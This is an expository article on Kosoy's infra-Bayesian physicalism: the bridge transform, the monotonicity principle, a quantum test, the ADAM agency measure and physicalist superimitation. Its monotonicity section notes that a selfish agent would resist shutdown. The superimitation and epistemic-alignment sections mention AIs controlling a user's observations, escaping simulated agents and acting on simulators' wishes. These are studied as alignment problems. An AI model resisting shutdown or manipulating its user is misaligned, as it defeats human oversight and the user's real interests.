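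The transform never shows that a program is certainly not running. In the constant universe, it also allows triples with a single output in α. Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world may turn out to be coarse. A description of tennis balls leaves out computations that appear in a description of atoms, and there may be something finer than atoms or quantum fields. The drawback is the monotonicity principle, a restriction on what the agent can value, which the next section examines.

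### Why precise probabilities fail

The example wouldn't work if the agent had a precise belief about the output. Suppose it is certain that the program outputs 0. In the constant universe, changing the output to 1 gives a pair that Θ excludes, so the triple in the second row fails and the program counts as running, although it has no effect on the physical bit. Giving each output a probability of exactly one half doesn't help either. If the physical state left the output open in some cases where it is 1, the test could change those outputs to 0, which would give output 0 a weight above one half, and Θ doesn't allow that. The same argument works with 0 and 1 exchanged. With complete Knightian uncertainty, Θ already contains both extremes, and the test can shift weight between them freely.

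So a precise distribution makes nearly every program count as always running, and Kosoy says this is why the theory needs infra-Bayesianism. The agent must also have infra-Bayesian uncertainty about its own future actions, because otherwise supposing that it acted differently would contradict its hypothesis.

This means which programs count as running depends partly on what the agent doesn't know. If its hypothesis assumes a mathematical fact, that fact counts as physically present everywhere. Kosoy and Appel recognize that this fits badly with a theory meant to give no observer a special place. They point out that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the physical state contains that fact. Another physicalist who knows the agent has learned it would have to agree. This answer is promising, but they haven't turned it into a theorem.

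### Choices and losses

To find itself in a hypothesis, the agent uses its own source code, a program G that takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that G responds to a red room by lifting the left hand, then that G responds by lifting the right. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe runs G on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

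The agent evaluates a policy similarly. It keeps only the members of the transformed belief that put all their weight on cases in which G acts according to the policy, and finds the largest expected loss among them. It then picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

If the agent applied this to every possible history, it would be responsible for what it does in simulations that start with false memories. It could then never rely on its memory, so it couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy only to real histories. A history such as "saw a red room, lifted the left hand, saw a green room" is real if the universe ran G on the red room and G's output there was to lift the left hand. If the history includes results from the agent's computer, these must also be correct. The history only has to be logically continuous, so an agent that falls asleep and wakes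 up with its memories intact still has a real history.

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses must transform each hypothesis first, drop its physical states, and then mix the results by their prior weights. Suppose a program runs in two possible universes, one where a bit copies the program's output and another where the bit is always the opposite. If the agent mixed these hypotheses half and half before the transform, the bit would look like a fair coin whatever the output, and the program would seem not to run.

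Dropping the physical states also makes it possible to compare hypotheses that describe the world in different terms. Losses depend only on y and α, which specify what programs output and which of them the universe runs. An agent can therefore care about the suffering of a stranger it will never observe, because that suffering is a computation. To value paperclips, an agent needs a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. It then wants the universe to run computations of that model that contain many paperclips. Defining losses over computations addresses AIXI's third problem, that its rewards depend only on what it observes.

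It also commits the agent to computationalism, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) defines as the view that a thing exists if the universe runs a particular computation anywhere and in any way. A physicalist agent therefore can't prefer a real paperclip to a simulated one. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, and Kosoy agreed that the agent's values can't distinguish between the two. She suggested that people may find this objectionable or liberating. The theory can't express values that depend on such distinctions.

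Kosoy and Appel checked that the new theory agrees with the old one when a selfish agent faces an ordinary environment, or a set of them. The physicalist loss of every policy then equals its Cartesian loss. The two losses can differ when the environment simulates the agent to predict it, as Omega might. The simulated run is then one of the agent's own experiences, so a selfish agent may count the loss from that run.

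Kosoy and Appel had not proved any regret bounds for physicalist agents. On AXRP, Kosoy says simple bounds should follow if a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in. The agent should then do as well as if it had known from the start. The 2021 theory also covers only finite sets, and they give no explicit simplicity prior for it.

### Copies and simulations

Filan asked how a physicalist would compare a universe that contains one person just like them with a universe that contains ten. Some people consider the two equally likely, other things being equal. Others think they are ten times as likely to be in the second, a view that philosophers call the self-indication assumption. The main rival, the self-sampling assumption, does not favor a universe for having more observers.

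In Kosoy's theory the number of identical copies makes no difference, because α records only whether the universe has run a program on a given input. Suppose the agent gives each of the two universes a prior probability of one half and would see a green room in either. After seeing the green room, it still bets as if each had probability one half, whereas someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would give the second a probability of 10/11.

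Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as two copies. Two servers in different rooms seem to count, and perhaps two servers side by side do too. It is less clear whether one computer counts as two if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or if it has thicker wires. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one, and concludes that the only well-defined distinction is between a program running and not running.

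The probability that the agent exists does matter. If the agent runs with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, its policy affects its expected loss nine times as much under the first. If the priors are equal, the first hypothesis therefore has nine times as much influence on its choice. This favors hypotheses that explain the agent's existence. But a hypothesis under which the universe runs the agent on every possible input usually has little influence, because everything happens whatever the agent does.

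Copies that observe different things are distinct. Suppose a company will run a selfish agent on 100 servers. On 99 of them it will wake up in a green room with a loss of 0.6, and on the other it will wake up in a red room with a loss of 0.2. Beforehand, the agent can choose to reduce the loss in the green room to 0.3, but this raises the loss in the red room to 0.25.

| Way of evaluating | Loss without the change | Loss with the change |
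|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 copies | 0.596 | about 0.30 |
| Average over the two histories | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| Best-off history | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents is the last of these. It takes the smallest loss among the histories the agent experiences and assumes the worst continuation for any history that breaks off early. Their agent refuses the change, although it would help 99 out of 100 copies.

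Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. The theory also permits a selfish agent to add up the benefits of both histories, and an agent that did so would accept the change. But no version permits the agent to give the green room 99 times the weight of the red one merely because more servers run it. A person about to enter the machine would probably expect to see green. The theory assigns no probability to seeing green, because both histories will occur and the agent plans for both. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human reasoning may need an additional theory that predicts which copy's experiences "I" will have.

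A Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism for itself, as one hypothesis among many. The hypothesis would have to include the agent's own source code, which for AIXI is infinitely long because no program computes AIXI. A metacognitive agent might be able to use a short version of its code that its computer can run. Kosoy thinks that this would make some of the problems of Cartesian agents less severe, but that researchers would still need the physicalist theory to work out what such an agent would believe.

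### A test on quantum mechanics

Kosoy regards quantum mechanics as a good test because people have disagreed for a century about what it implies exists. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of any single measurement, but no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make together, such as measurements of a particle's exact position and momentum. In the Copenhagen interpretation, an observation makes the quantum state collapse to match the result. In the many-worlds interpretation, the state never collapses and every result occurs in some branch, which makes it hard to explain why some results are more probable than others.

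In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Gergely Szűcs models an agent as a policy with a memory tape. The agent and its environment evolve together without collapse. The physical state lists a value for every possible measurement on the combined system. Szűcs assumes that the values for each single measurement follow the Born rule, but assumes nothing about the correlations between measurements. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. The bridge transform then determines which histories the universe runs the agent on.

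On AXRP in 2022, before these results, Kosoy described the worst case as a lazy universe, with whatever correlations require the fewest computations. She expected only one copy of the agent to exist, except in strange experiments on the agent itself. Szűcs found that this is wrong even for one measurement of a quantum bit with two equally probable results. In the Copenhagen interpretation, each result has a 0.5 probability of not occurring. In the physicalist version, the probability that no copy of the agent sees a given result is at most about 0.13. The probability that both results occur, each seen by its own copy of the agent, is therefore at least 0.73.

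Szűcs considers a set of histories with Born probability p and proves that the maximum probability that no copy experiences any of them lies between 1 − √(p(2 − p)) and 1 − p. This maximum is between 0.13 and 0.5 when p is 0.5, and above 0.999998 when p is one in a trillion. A long series of results that would contradict the Born rule has a tiny p, so an agent that judges by the worst case can ignore it, much as a physicist would. Kosoy describes the result as a version of many worlds in which only some branches exist, with definite probabilities.

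If an agent can always get from any observed state to any other, the two interpretations also agree in the long run about what it should do, and the lowest achievable loss per step is the same in the limit. Without this condition, they can differ permanently. For example, suppose that seeing one result gives a loss of 0, seeing the other gives a loss of 1, and each has a Born probability of one half. The expected loss is 0.5 under Copenhagen and about 0.13 for the physicalist agent, whose loss function depends on the better-off copy.

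In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend in a closed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend's observation collapsed the state, she should expect Wigner's measurement to have two equally likely results. If nothing collapsed, one result is certain. A physicalist friend whose losses depend on Wigner's result picks the policy that is best if nothing collapsed, so her expectations are consistent with Wigner's. In a comment on *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a reader objected that the Copenhagen interpretation is also consistent here if one treats collapse merely as a tool for predicting observations. Kosoy wants more than this because an agent may care about things it doesn't observe, and such a tool can't be used to calculate probabilities for those things.

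Kosoy calls the result a milestone and says she wasn't sure it would work. It is a test of consistency, since Szűcs assumes the Born rule rather than deriving it. His model also keeps an explicit boundary between agent and environment, which physicalism is supposed to do without, and stipulates how the agent's policy affects the physical world. In a more realistic model, that dependence would follow from a theory of how the agent came to exist, which nobody has formalized. The proofs use the 2021 definitions, and Kosoy notes that someone still has to check whether they hold in the later version of the theory, which drops the monotonicity principle.

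## Values that cannot count a computation as bad: the monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's loss L(y, α) depends on y, the outputs of all programs, and on α, the set of possible outputs that the physical state leaves open. A smaller α means that the physical state settles more of the outputs, so the universe runs more computations. The monotonicity principle requires, for every y, that

L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α is a subset of α′.

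In other words, running an additional computation can never make an outcome worse.

In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the monotonicity principle follows from the bridge transform and was not chosen as a rule about values. The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. If the transformed belief contains some weighting, it also contains every weighting that moves part of the weight from a set α to one of its subsets. Murphy picks the weighting with the largest expected loss, so Murphy can move weight to a subset wherever that would be worse for the agent. An agent whose loss function violates the principle therefore acts as if it had a different loss function, which gives each α the highest loss among α and its subsets.

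Suppose an agent cares about two programs, one that amounts to a happy life and one to a life of suffering. The table leaves out cases where the universe runs only part of a program.

| Programs the universe runs | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Happy life only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Suffering only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer wanted an agent that would make sacrifices to prevent the suffering, but this one would not give up even 0.001, because Murphy can always add the suffering back. Kosoy told Filan that something finer than quantum fields might encode many suffering humans.

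The principle compares two universes only when one runs everything the other runs and more. It does not rank the happy life alone against the suffering life alone, so an agent may prefer the happy life, as the agent in the table does. The loss may also depend on outputs in any way. If a program simulates a woman's day and outputs whether she enjoyed it, the agent can prefer that the answer be yes, but if the answer is no, the agent can't prefer that the program not run.

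For given outputs, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world can never do harm, whatever happens in it. A selfish agent must consider its own death the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. It can also never object to additional copies of itself.

### Four ways to live with it

In the conversation with Filan, Kosoy called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. About a year after the original post, she wrote that the principle's apparent conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to the theory. She said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", though physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction. The 2021 post lists four possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible.

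One possible explanation for human preferences that violate the monotonicity principle is that only perfect physicalists must obey it, and people are not perfect physicalists. They didn't need to be in order to survive and reproduce, and they took centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. A commenter suggested that evolution made people dread some kinds of suffering so strongly that, as a side effect, they can prefer not to exist. This might explain the preferences, but an AI that serves people has to represent those preferences whatever their origin. Kosoy and Appel thought this might require another theory, about Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe.

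The second possibility is that the mathematics is flawed. One fix would be to keep only the members of the transformed belief that leave as many outputs open as possible. Kosoy and Appel regarded this as too easy. It would break the agreement between coarse and detailed descriptions of the same world, which they expected to harm learning.

The third response reinterprets a preference for death over some lives as a belief about what follows death. An agent has never died before, so it can't be certain what follows. Suppose death with no afterlife has a loss of 1 and a life of torture has a loss of 0.9. An agent that is sure there is no afterlife chooses torture. If it gives a probability of 0.2 to an afterlife with a loss of 0.3, dying has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and it chooses death. But strong evidence against an afterlife would reverse the choice, and people who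 consider some lives worse than death need not be hoping for an afterlife.

The last option is to accept the principle. Kosoy and Appel argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would probably still do nearly what the user wants. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a worse future, but it would face only those two choices if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it usually has no incentive to. They mention one exception, an AI that gives each of its users a separate world as a compromise. Alice's world might then contain things Bob considers atrocities.

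Simulation is a more ordinary problem. An AI trying to predict how people react to pain could learn a lot by simulating them in detail, and a monotonic agent would not count the simulated pain itself as bad.

### A transform that can rule programs out

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren returned to the second possibility in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with all the mathematics. Its central new definition is the computationalist hypothesis, a supracontribution over pairs (y, α) that satisfies two conditions.

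1. It gives weight only to pairs in which y belongs to α.
2. Take any member and any function s from Γ to Γ, replace y by s(y) in every pair, and delete the pairs in which s(y) is not in α. The result must also be a member.

Suppose a program can output 1, 2 or 3. If a hypothesis allows a physical state that leaves all three outputs open while the true output is 1, then by the second condition it must also allow the true output to be 2 or 3. An agent with such a hypothesis therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it. Neither condition requires the hypothesis to include smaller sets α, the requirement that led to the monotonicity principle.

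Ogren calls the 2021 transform liberal and defines a conservative one in four steps.

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal members. These are the ones to which one can't add weight, and in which one can't move weight to larger sets α, without leaving the transformed belief.
3. Add everything that results from changing outputs as in the second condition above.
4. Add all mixtures and limits, and everything obtained by lowering weights, so that the result is again a supracontribution.

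In the last section's constant universe, where the physical bit is always 0, the liberal transform also allowed α to contain a single output. Step 2 removes that case, so the program certainly does not run there. The program still certainly runs in the copying universe. An agent can now distinguish a universe that contains a life of suffering from one that doesn't, so it can act on the losses the designer intended.

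The change also gives selfish agents more options, such as averaging the losses of the different histories they experience. The 2021 loss function counted only the best-off copy. Monotonicity ruled out averaging because adding a history with a loss of 0.6 to one with a loss of 0.2 raises the average to 0.4.

The agent can also avoid what Ogren calls mindcrime, which here means harming minds by simulating them. It can use rough reasoning to narrow down how a person would react to something terrible, without running the detailed simulation that would show the full reaction.

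### What the new version keeps and loses

Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and can produce every such hypothesis. Applying the transform again, with α in the role of the physical state, changes nothing. Intersections and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist, so an agent can combine them and have a prior over them.

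Another result concerns programs that may or may not run, depending on other programs. If a company starts a simulation exactly when a certain number is prime, the universe must also compute whether that number is prime. Ogren considers these properties unsurprising and counts them as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

Under the liberal transform, making a belief more precise never adds possibilities to the result. This property fails under the conservative transform. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single physical state and one program that outputs 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the transform leaves both outputs open, so the program certainly does not run. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the program certainly runs, a possibility its earlier belief had excluded.

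The agent's initial belief expressed complete ignorance, but the conservative transform turns it into certainty that physics and the program are unconnected. Coarse descriptions have the same problem. If a model describes only tennis balls, the agent concludes that atoms run no computations except those that affect the balls. Unlike a monotonic agent, which can never rule out hidden suffering, this agent rules out any suffering that its hypothesis omits. It can still give weight to more detailed hypotheses, but its caution then depends on its prior.

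Kosoy and Appel rejected a very similar repair in 2021 because of this defect, and Ogren proves nothing about whether the defect harms learning. Ogren regards the monotonicity problem as solved and calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Physicalism still needs a suitable definition of regret, and then regret bounds.

Kosoy has sketched a definition in which the agent, like the metacognitive agents described earlier, has to learn only about computations. But this works only if the agent can ignore the side effects of running programs, which it can't do if it considers some programs terrible to run. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to be unconcerned about mindcrime on a single trusted computer. It would then ignore simulated suffering on the computer where it runs its experiments.

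Nobody has shown that either transform is the only one that satisfies some reasonable list of properties. Ogren proposes looking for such a proof, which could support one of the current definitions or lead to a better one. Until then, the choice between the two transforms depends on whether one would rather give up ordinary human values or consistency between coarse and detailed beliefs.

### Which programs count

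An old objection to computational theories of the mind is that, with a suitable code, one can read any computation into any object, even a rock. The bridge transform doesn't rely on such a code, and it doesn't count a rock as running a program if the rock would be the same whatever the program outputs.

The resulting notion of running a program is very broad. Ogren points out that the universe computes 7 × 9 if anyone works it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. It doesn't matter how the universe arrives at the output, so a designer must choose carefully which programs represent the things the agent values. Suppose one program outputs a complete description of how a woman would react to torture, and another outputs only whether she would scream. Someone who infers that she would scream makes the physical state depend on the second program's output,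 without running the first in full. If the designer had chosen the second program to represent her suffering, the inference alone would count as suffering.

Kosoy and Appel give a partial answer. They prove that with the 2021 transform, adding redundant programs, whose outputs follow from those of programs already on the list, changes nothing about the others. They leave it to the agent's values to determine which computations matter.

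### Why only computations matter

The theory also assumes that only computations have value. Kosoy and Appel have a technical reason for this. An agent that valued physical paperclips would need a rule for finding them in each hypothesis's description of physics, and this would be another bridge rule with the same problems as the old ones. For example, the agent would take seriously a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles as soon as all paperclips are red. This is a good reason to build an agent with computationalist values, but it doesn't show that computationalism is true.

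Computationalist values also depend on how a designer defines things. The designer of an agent that values diamonds could define them by their chemical properties or by their molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no uniquely right choice. They also don't know how to define such values if the theory of physics involves chance.

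In an online exchange with Kosoy, another researcher granted that the theory gives consistent answers to many puzzles, but considered it only a plausible guess. To take it seriously, the researcher would have to believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. The researcher wanted an argument that starts from ordinary confusions, such as whether a person becomes a different algorithm after drinking alcohol, and resolves them. Kosoy replied that she considers explanations of people's intuitions useful evidence, but unreliable because human psychology is complex. She judges a philosophical claim by whether it leads to an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. By that standard, the missing regret bounds are a serious gap.

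### Planning without an update rule

Kosoy described the formalism to Filan as "updateless", because the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and never revises its beliefs. This is a practical problem because, with two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, the agent has to choose an action for each of 349,525 histories.

An ordinary agent can discard branches that did not occur. But when a physicalist agent sees a green room, it can't discard the history in which it sees a red room, because that history may be just as real and may affect its loss.

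Kosoy answers that a good policy behaves much as if the agent had updated. What the agent does after a history depends mainly on the hypotheses that seem likely given that history. Kosoy and Appel also prove that an agent can account for a mathematical fact before or after applying the 2021 transform and get the same result, once it removes the excluded outputs from α. They give no comparable rule for observations of the physical world.

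## An AI that infers its user's goals: measures of agency and physicalist superimitation

A physicalist agent can have goals that concern the whole universe, but someone has to supply them. Kosoy's alignment proposal would have the AI infer its user's goals and then pursue them better than the user could. The obstacle is AIXI's fifth problem, the lack of any method for determining an agent's goals. Suppose a woman at a fruit stall always takes an apple and never a pear. She may like apples and choose well, or she may like pears and always choose badly. Her only goal may also be to behave exactly as she does, which would make any behavior optimal. More observations won't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does next.

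According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from such reasoning that nobody can infer a utility function from behavior alone. Kosoy disagrees and proposes scoring each explanation by the skill it attributes to the agent minus the explanation's complexity.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined a measure of intelligence that applies to any policy. It is essentially the policy's expected reward under AIXI's prior,

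Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that computes it. AIXI has the highest possible score, so the measure indicates how close a system comes to this ideal.

The first of Kosoy's two complaints is that the score depends on the programming language used to measure K. Suppose that in some language a one-bit program describes an environment that gives full reward to anyone who always presses button 5. That environment has a weight of 1/2, so a device that can only press button 5 scores at least 0.5. In a language where the same environment takes 30 bits, its weight is less than one in a billion.

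Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. An extra 30 bits hardly matter for a string that takes a million bits to describe. In the Legg-Hutter measure, the same 30 bits divide an environment's weight by about a billion, and no theorem gives a comparable bound on the change in score.

Her second complaint is that the measure presupposes a goal. Legg and Hutter treat reward as something the agent observes, so their score measures how well a system collects that reward. A system that is very good at pursuing a different goal may still get a low score.

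### A score that includes the goal

The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) makes both the goal and the prior part of the explanation. Kosoy's tentative definition is

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [C(π, U, M) − K(U, M)].

- U is a computable utility function, which gives every infinite history of actions and observations a value between 0 and 1.
- M is a programming language, which determines a simplicity prior over environments.
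- C(π, U, M) is the smallest K(π′) among all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π, given U and the prior from M. It measures how much description it takes to do as well as π.
- K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both U and M. It penalizes contrived explanations.

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and plays chess well. The goal of winning at chess and a suitable prior together take 200 bits, and no policy shorter than 900 bits plays as well. As an explanation of the policy, this goal and prior have a score of 900 − 200 = 700.

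The contrived goal gives a history the value 1 if it agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. No other behavior does as well by this goal, so the first term rises to 1,000. But specifying this goal requires specifying the policy, which takes about 1,000 bits, so the score is about 0. No goal explains a rock's behavior well either, because if the rock's policy takes 10 bits to describe, the first term can't exceed 10.

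ADAM also rejects the explanation that the woman likes pears, but for a different reason. If she liked pears, she would be doing as badly as possible, so the simplest policy of all would do at least as well, and the first term would be close to zero. This follows from defining an agent as something good at reaching its goals. ADAM gives a principled reason to prefer some combinations of goals and incompetence over others, though it doesn't refute the claim that many of them fit the same behavior.

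Kosoy lists four properties that she describes as easy to check.

1. AIXI's ADAM is infinite, because no computable policy does as well as AIXI at AIXI's own goal.
2. A computable policy's ADAM is at most the length of its own description (up to a constant), because the policy is one of those that do as well as itself. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the description that contribute to agency, which in the chess example is 700 out of 1,000.
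3. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores.
4. Changing the language in which one measures K changes ADAM by at most a constant.

The fourth property addresses Kosoy's first complaint about the Legg-Hutter measure, and the maximum over U addresses the second. ADAM still has AIXI's other problems, and K is uncomputable. Kosoy expects to replace both K and the priors once somebody finds a frugal universal prior.

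Beyond these properties, she knows little about ADAM. One variant uses the probability that a policy drawn from a simplicity prior does as well, instead of the length of the shortest policy that does as well. How closely the variants agree is an open problem. She expects most policies to be unagentic, and conjectures that a program can't get around this by using coin tosses. She also asks how densely the possible scores are spaced.

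A finite-state policy with 100 internal states, two possible observations and two actions needs a table of 200 transitions at about 6.6 bits each, plus one bit per state for the action. Its ADAM is therefore at most about 1,400. It is also an open problem whether any such policy comes close to that limit.

### From a score to a goal

If the prior is known, the natural goals to attribute to a policy are those that attain or nearly attain the maximum in ADAM. For a rock, these goals may differ greatly from one another. Kosoy hopes that they become stable as ADAM grows, so that a highly agentic policy nearly determines its goal.

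Even optimal behavior doesn't fully determine an agent's utility function. Suppose an agent's first observation is either rain or sun, and it can't influence which. Halving the utility of every history that begins with rain changes none of its choices, because it never has to choose between a rainy history and a sunny one. Kosoy therefore conjectured only that goals are locally unique. If an AIXI agent's policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around any given history, each function should be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other among histories that share the same beginning. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. So it remains unproved that goals can be recovered in this sense, even from an ideal agent with a known prior.

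People are far from ideal, and the formula can count a regular error as a goal. Suppose a man pursues money sensibly, except that he buys a lottery ticket every Saturday. The goal of having money takes 200 bits to describe, and the shortest policy that earns as much as his does takes 500, so this goal scores 300. The goal of having money and lottery tickets takes 210 bits, and the shortest policy that does as well by that standard takes 530, so it scores 320. Because the second score is higher, ADAM attributes to him a taste for lottery tickets.

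Kosoy points out that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational and usually change it once they learn about it. A policy specifies what the man would do after any history, including one in which somebody explains the odds to him. If he would then stop buying tickets, the second goal fits his whole policy less well. Whether this is enough to separate errors from values depends on how people would respond to explanations they have never heard, and the AI would need information about those responses.

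### Doing better than the original

Superimitation is Kosoy's term for taking an agent's policy and producing behavior that pursues the same goals significantly better. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behavior, but it is usually used only to match that behavior or remove noise from it.

An imitator can presumably infer an agent's goal perfectly only if the agent has infinite ADAM, in which case the imitator can't pursue that goal any better than the agent already does. If the agent's ADAM is finite, the error in the inferred goal may cancel whatever the imitator gains by optimizing harder. The imitator therefore needs some advantage that doesn't come from the inference.

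The imitator might have extra sensors and actuators. It would then translate its richer observations into the kind the original receives and apply the original's utility function to them. But an AI having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is different from that person enjoying themselves.

Alternatively, the imitator and the original could act side by side, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine helps a person whose goal it doesn't know at first. Unlike that machine, the imitator would know the original's full policy in advance. But if the original's utility depends on what the original observes, the imitator can satisfy it by controlling those observations, in effect putting the person in an experience machine. It is also unclear how the imitator could see everything the original sees.

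Kosoy prefers to give the imitator a faster computer. Metacognitive agents, which run programs and learn from the results, can model this. The original agent and the imitator may both approach the ideal of being able to run every computation, but the imitator approaches it faster. She considers this a better model of cognitive power than better inputs and outputs, such as extra cameras and motors, and thinks an AI that relied only on those might be very uncompetitive.

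### How the AI would find its user

Superimitation requires the user's policy, but a recording of the user's behavior doesn't show what the user would have done in other circumstances. It is also unclear where the user ends and the environment begins. The boundary could be at the retina and the muscles, the surface of the brain, or the cortex, and inner speech might or might not count as output. Even if the boundary were settled, an AI that receives signals from sensors on the user's muscles might learn to serve the sensors rather than the user.

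Physicalist superimitation addresses these problems with an agent detector. The bridge transform indicates which computations a hypothetical universe runs, and ADAM indicates which of those computations are agents. Each detected agent is a program, so it defines a response to every possible input, including those it never received. The detector would list every agent in the universe, including animals, aliens, other AIs and people long dead, and the AI must pick out one of them.

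To identify the user, Kosoy uses a notion of causality between computations. One program influences another if its output affects whether the second program runs or what input it receives. Suppose the AI starts running in a room with a person who can read everything it prints on a terminal, while it watches the person through a camera. Each influences the other within seconds. No other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI early in the AI's history, so this loop identifies the person as the user.

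The AI also uses causality to identify when it begins to influence the user. It imitates only the user as they were before then, so it has nothing to gain by making the user easier to please. Different programs can be equivalent descriptions of this earlier user, and Kosoy would probably choose between them by simplicity.

The simplest version of the protocol has five steps.

1. In each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents.
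2. Identify the user among them.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the AI's prior, using in each hypothesis the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

Suppose two hypotheses remain, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Plan X gives the user a utility of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while plan Y gives 0.6 and 0.8. The expected utility of X is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and that of Y is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, so the AI chooses Y.

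Kosoy thinks this is probably not the best way to combine the possible users, because it doesn't allow acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by anticipating each other's choices. One possible user might give up a little in their own universe for a larger benefit, by their own standards, in another's. She therefore suggests two optional steps, in which the AI also infers each possible user's prior and then carries out Nash bargaining among all the possible users, with the policy from step 5 as the fallback if they don't agree. She leaves the extension from one user to a group for later work.

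The 2022 version of the proposal was called PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI looked for its precursors, meaning agents who could have prevented it from ever running, and then had to pick its user from among them. The 2023 version uses the causal loop instead. In a 2022 comment on her and Appel's original post about physicalism, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. A year later she stressed that the case for a theory of agents is much more robust than the case for this protocol, and in her request for funding she describes physicalist superimitation as "one candidate approach".

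### Acting on the user's own beliefs

Kosoy wants to prove that an AI of this kind would at least approximately maximize the user's expected utility, calculated from the user's own beliefs. Someone with the user's goals and beliefs would choose an AI that meets this criterion if they had to decide which AI to run.

An AI that starts with its user's beliefs can still become better informed than the user, because it can observe more. If the user thinks a bridge is safe with probability 0.9, an AI that starts from the same belief and then detects a crack will avoid the bridge, as the user would after seeing the crack.

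The criterion requires the AI to have the right utility function, which is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. The AI must also start from beliefs close enough to the user's, which Kosoy calls epistemic alignment. She argues that epistemic alignment implies inner alignment, meaning that the learning process doesn't produce a model that is itself an agent with harmful goals. In learning theory, such a model is one of the hypotheses the AI may come to believe. If the AI's initial beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may adopt a hypothesis that the user would have rejected.

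In Christiano's simulation argument, for example, the AI comes to believe that distant beings are simulating it and does what they want. In another example, a metacognitive AI is certain that running a program never has side effects. It simulates a dangerous agent, which then escapes from the simulation.

The case for epistemic alignment depends on an informal claim that Kosoy calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. If two physicalist agents live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence, they should come to act as if they had similar beliefs.

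The claim fails for Cartesian agents. Suppose Alice has far more influence over the world than Bob. Beings who want to affect the world then have more reason to simulate what Alice sees, so a Cartesian Alice assigns a much higher probability to being in a simulation than Bob does. Even if both come to believe they are in simulations, they will often believe in different ones, because Alice expects simulators interested in her point of view and Bob expects simulators interested in his.

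Now suppose that Alice and Bob are both physicalists and that Alice observes Bob closely. Simulators who want to fool Alice must show her a convincing Bob, which requires running Bob's program. A physicalist exists wherever a universe runs their program, so Bob must take this simulation as seriously as Alice does. In the alignment protocol, the AI corresponds to Alice and the user to Bob.

Even if the conjecture is true, the beliefs that the AI and its user share could be false. If both gave the simulation hypothesis a high probability, the AI would act on it and still satisfy Kosoy's criterion. Her defense against this is a separate expectation that simulation hypotheses lose their main advantage when agents no longer need bridge rules.

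The simulators might also use a crude copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but not one the user would recognize as themselves. The real user would have no reason to believe the hypothesis. But within it, the crude copy would be the agent interacting with the AI, and the simulators could have given it any goals they liked. Kosoy doubts that a crude copy would work, because the AI must be unable to tell the simulation from the ordinary world. If it could work, she would make the agent detector accept rough copies as the user too. This would restore the agreement, but it would also give the detector more ways to find the wrong agent.

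The priors of the AI and the user will also differ somewhat. Kosoy compares this to the difference between simplicity priors defined with two different programming languages. If the agents can learn the truth safely, their priors stop mattering, but in a world with traps some difference will remain. She thinks this remaining difference may not be critical, or that the protocol may have to rely more on the prior it infers from the user.

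### Whether people fit the theory

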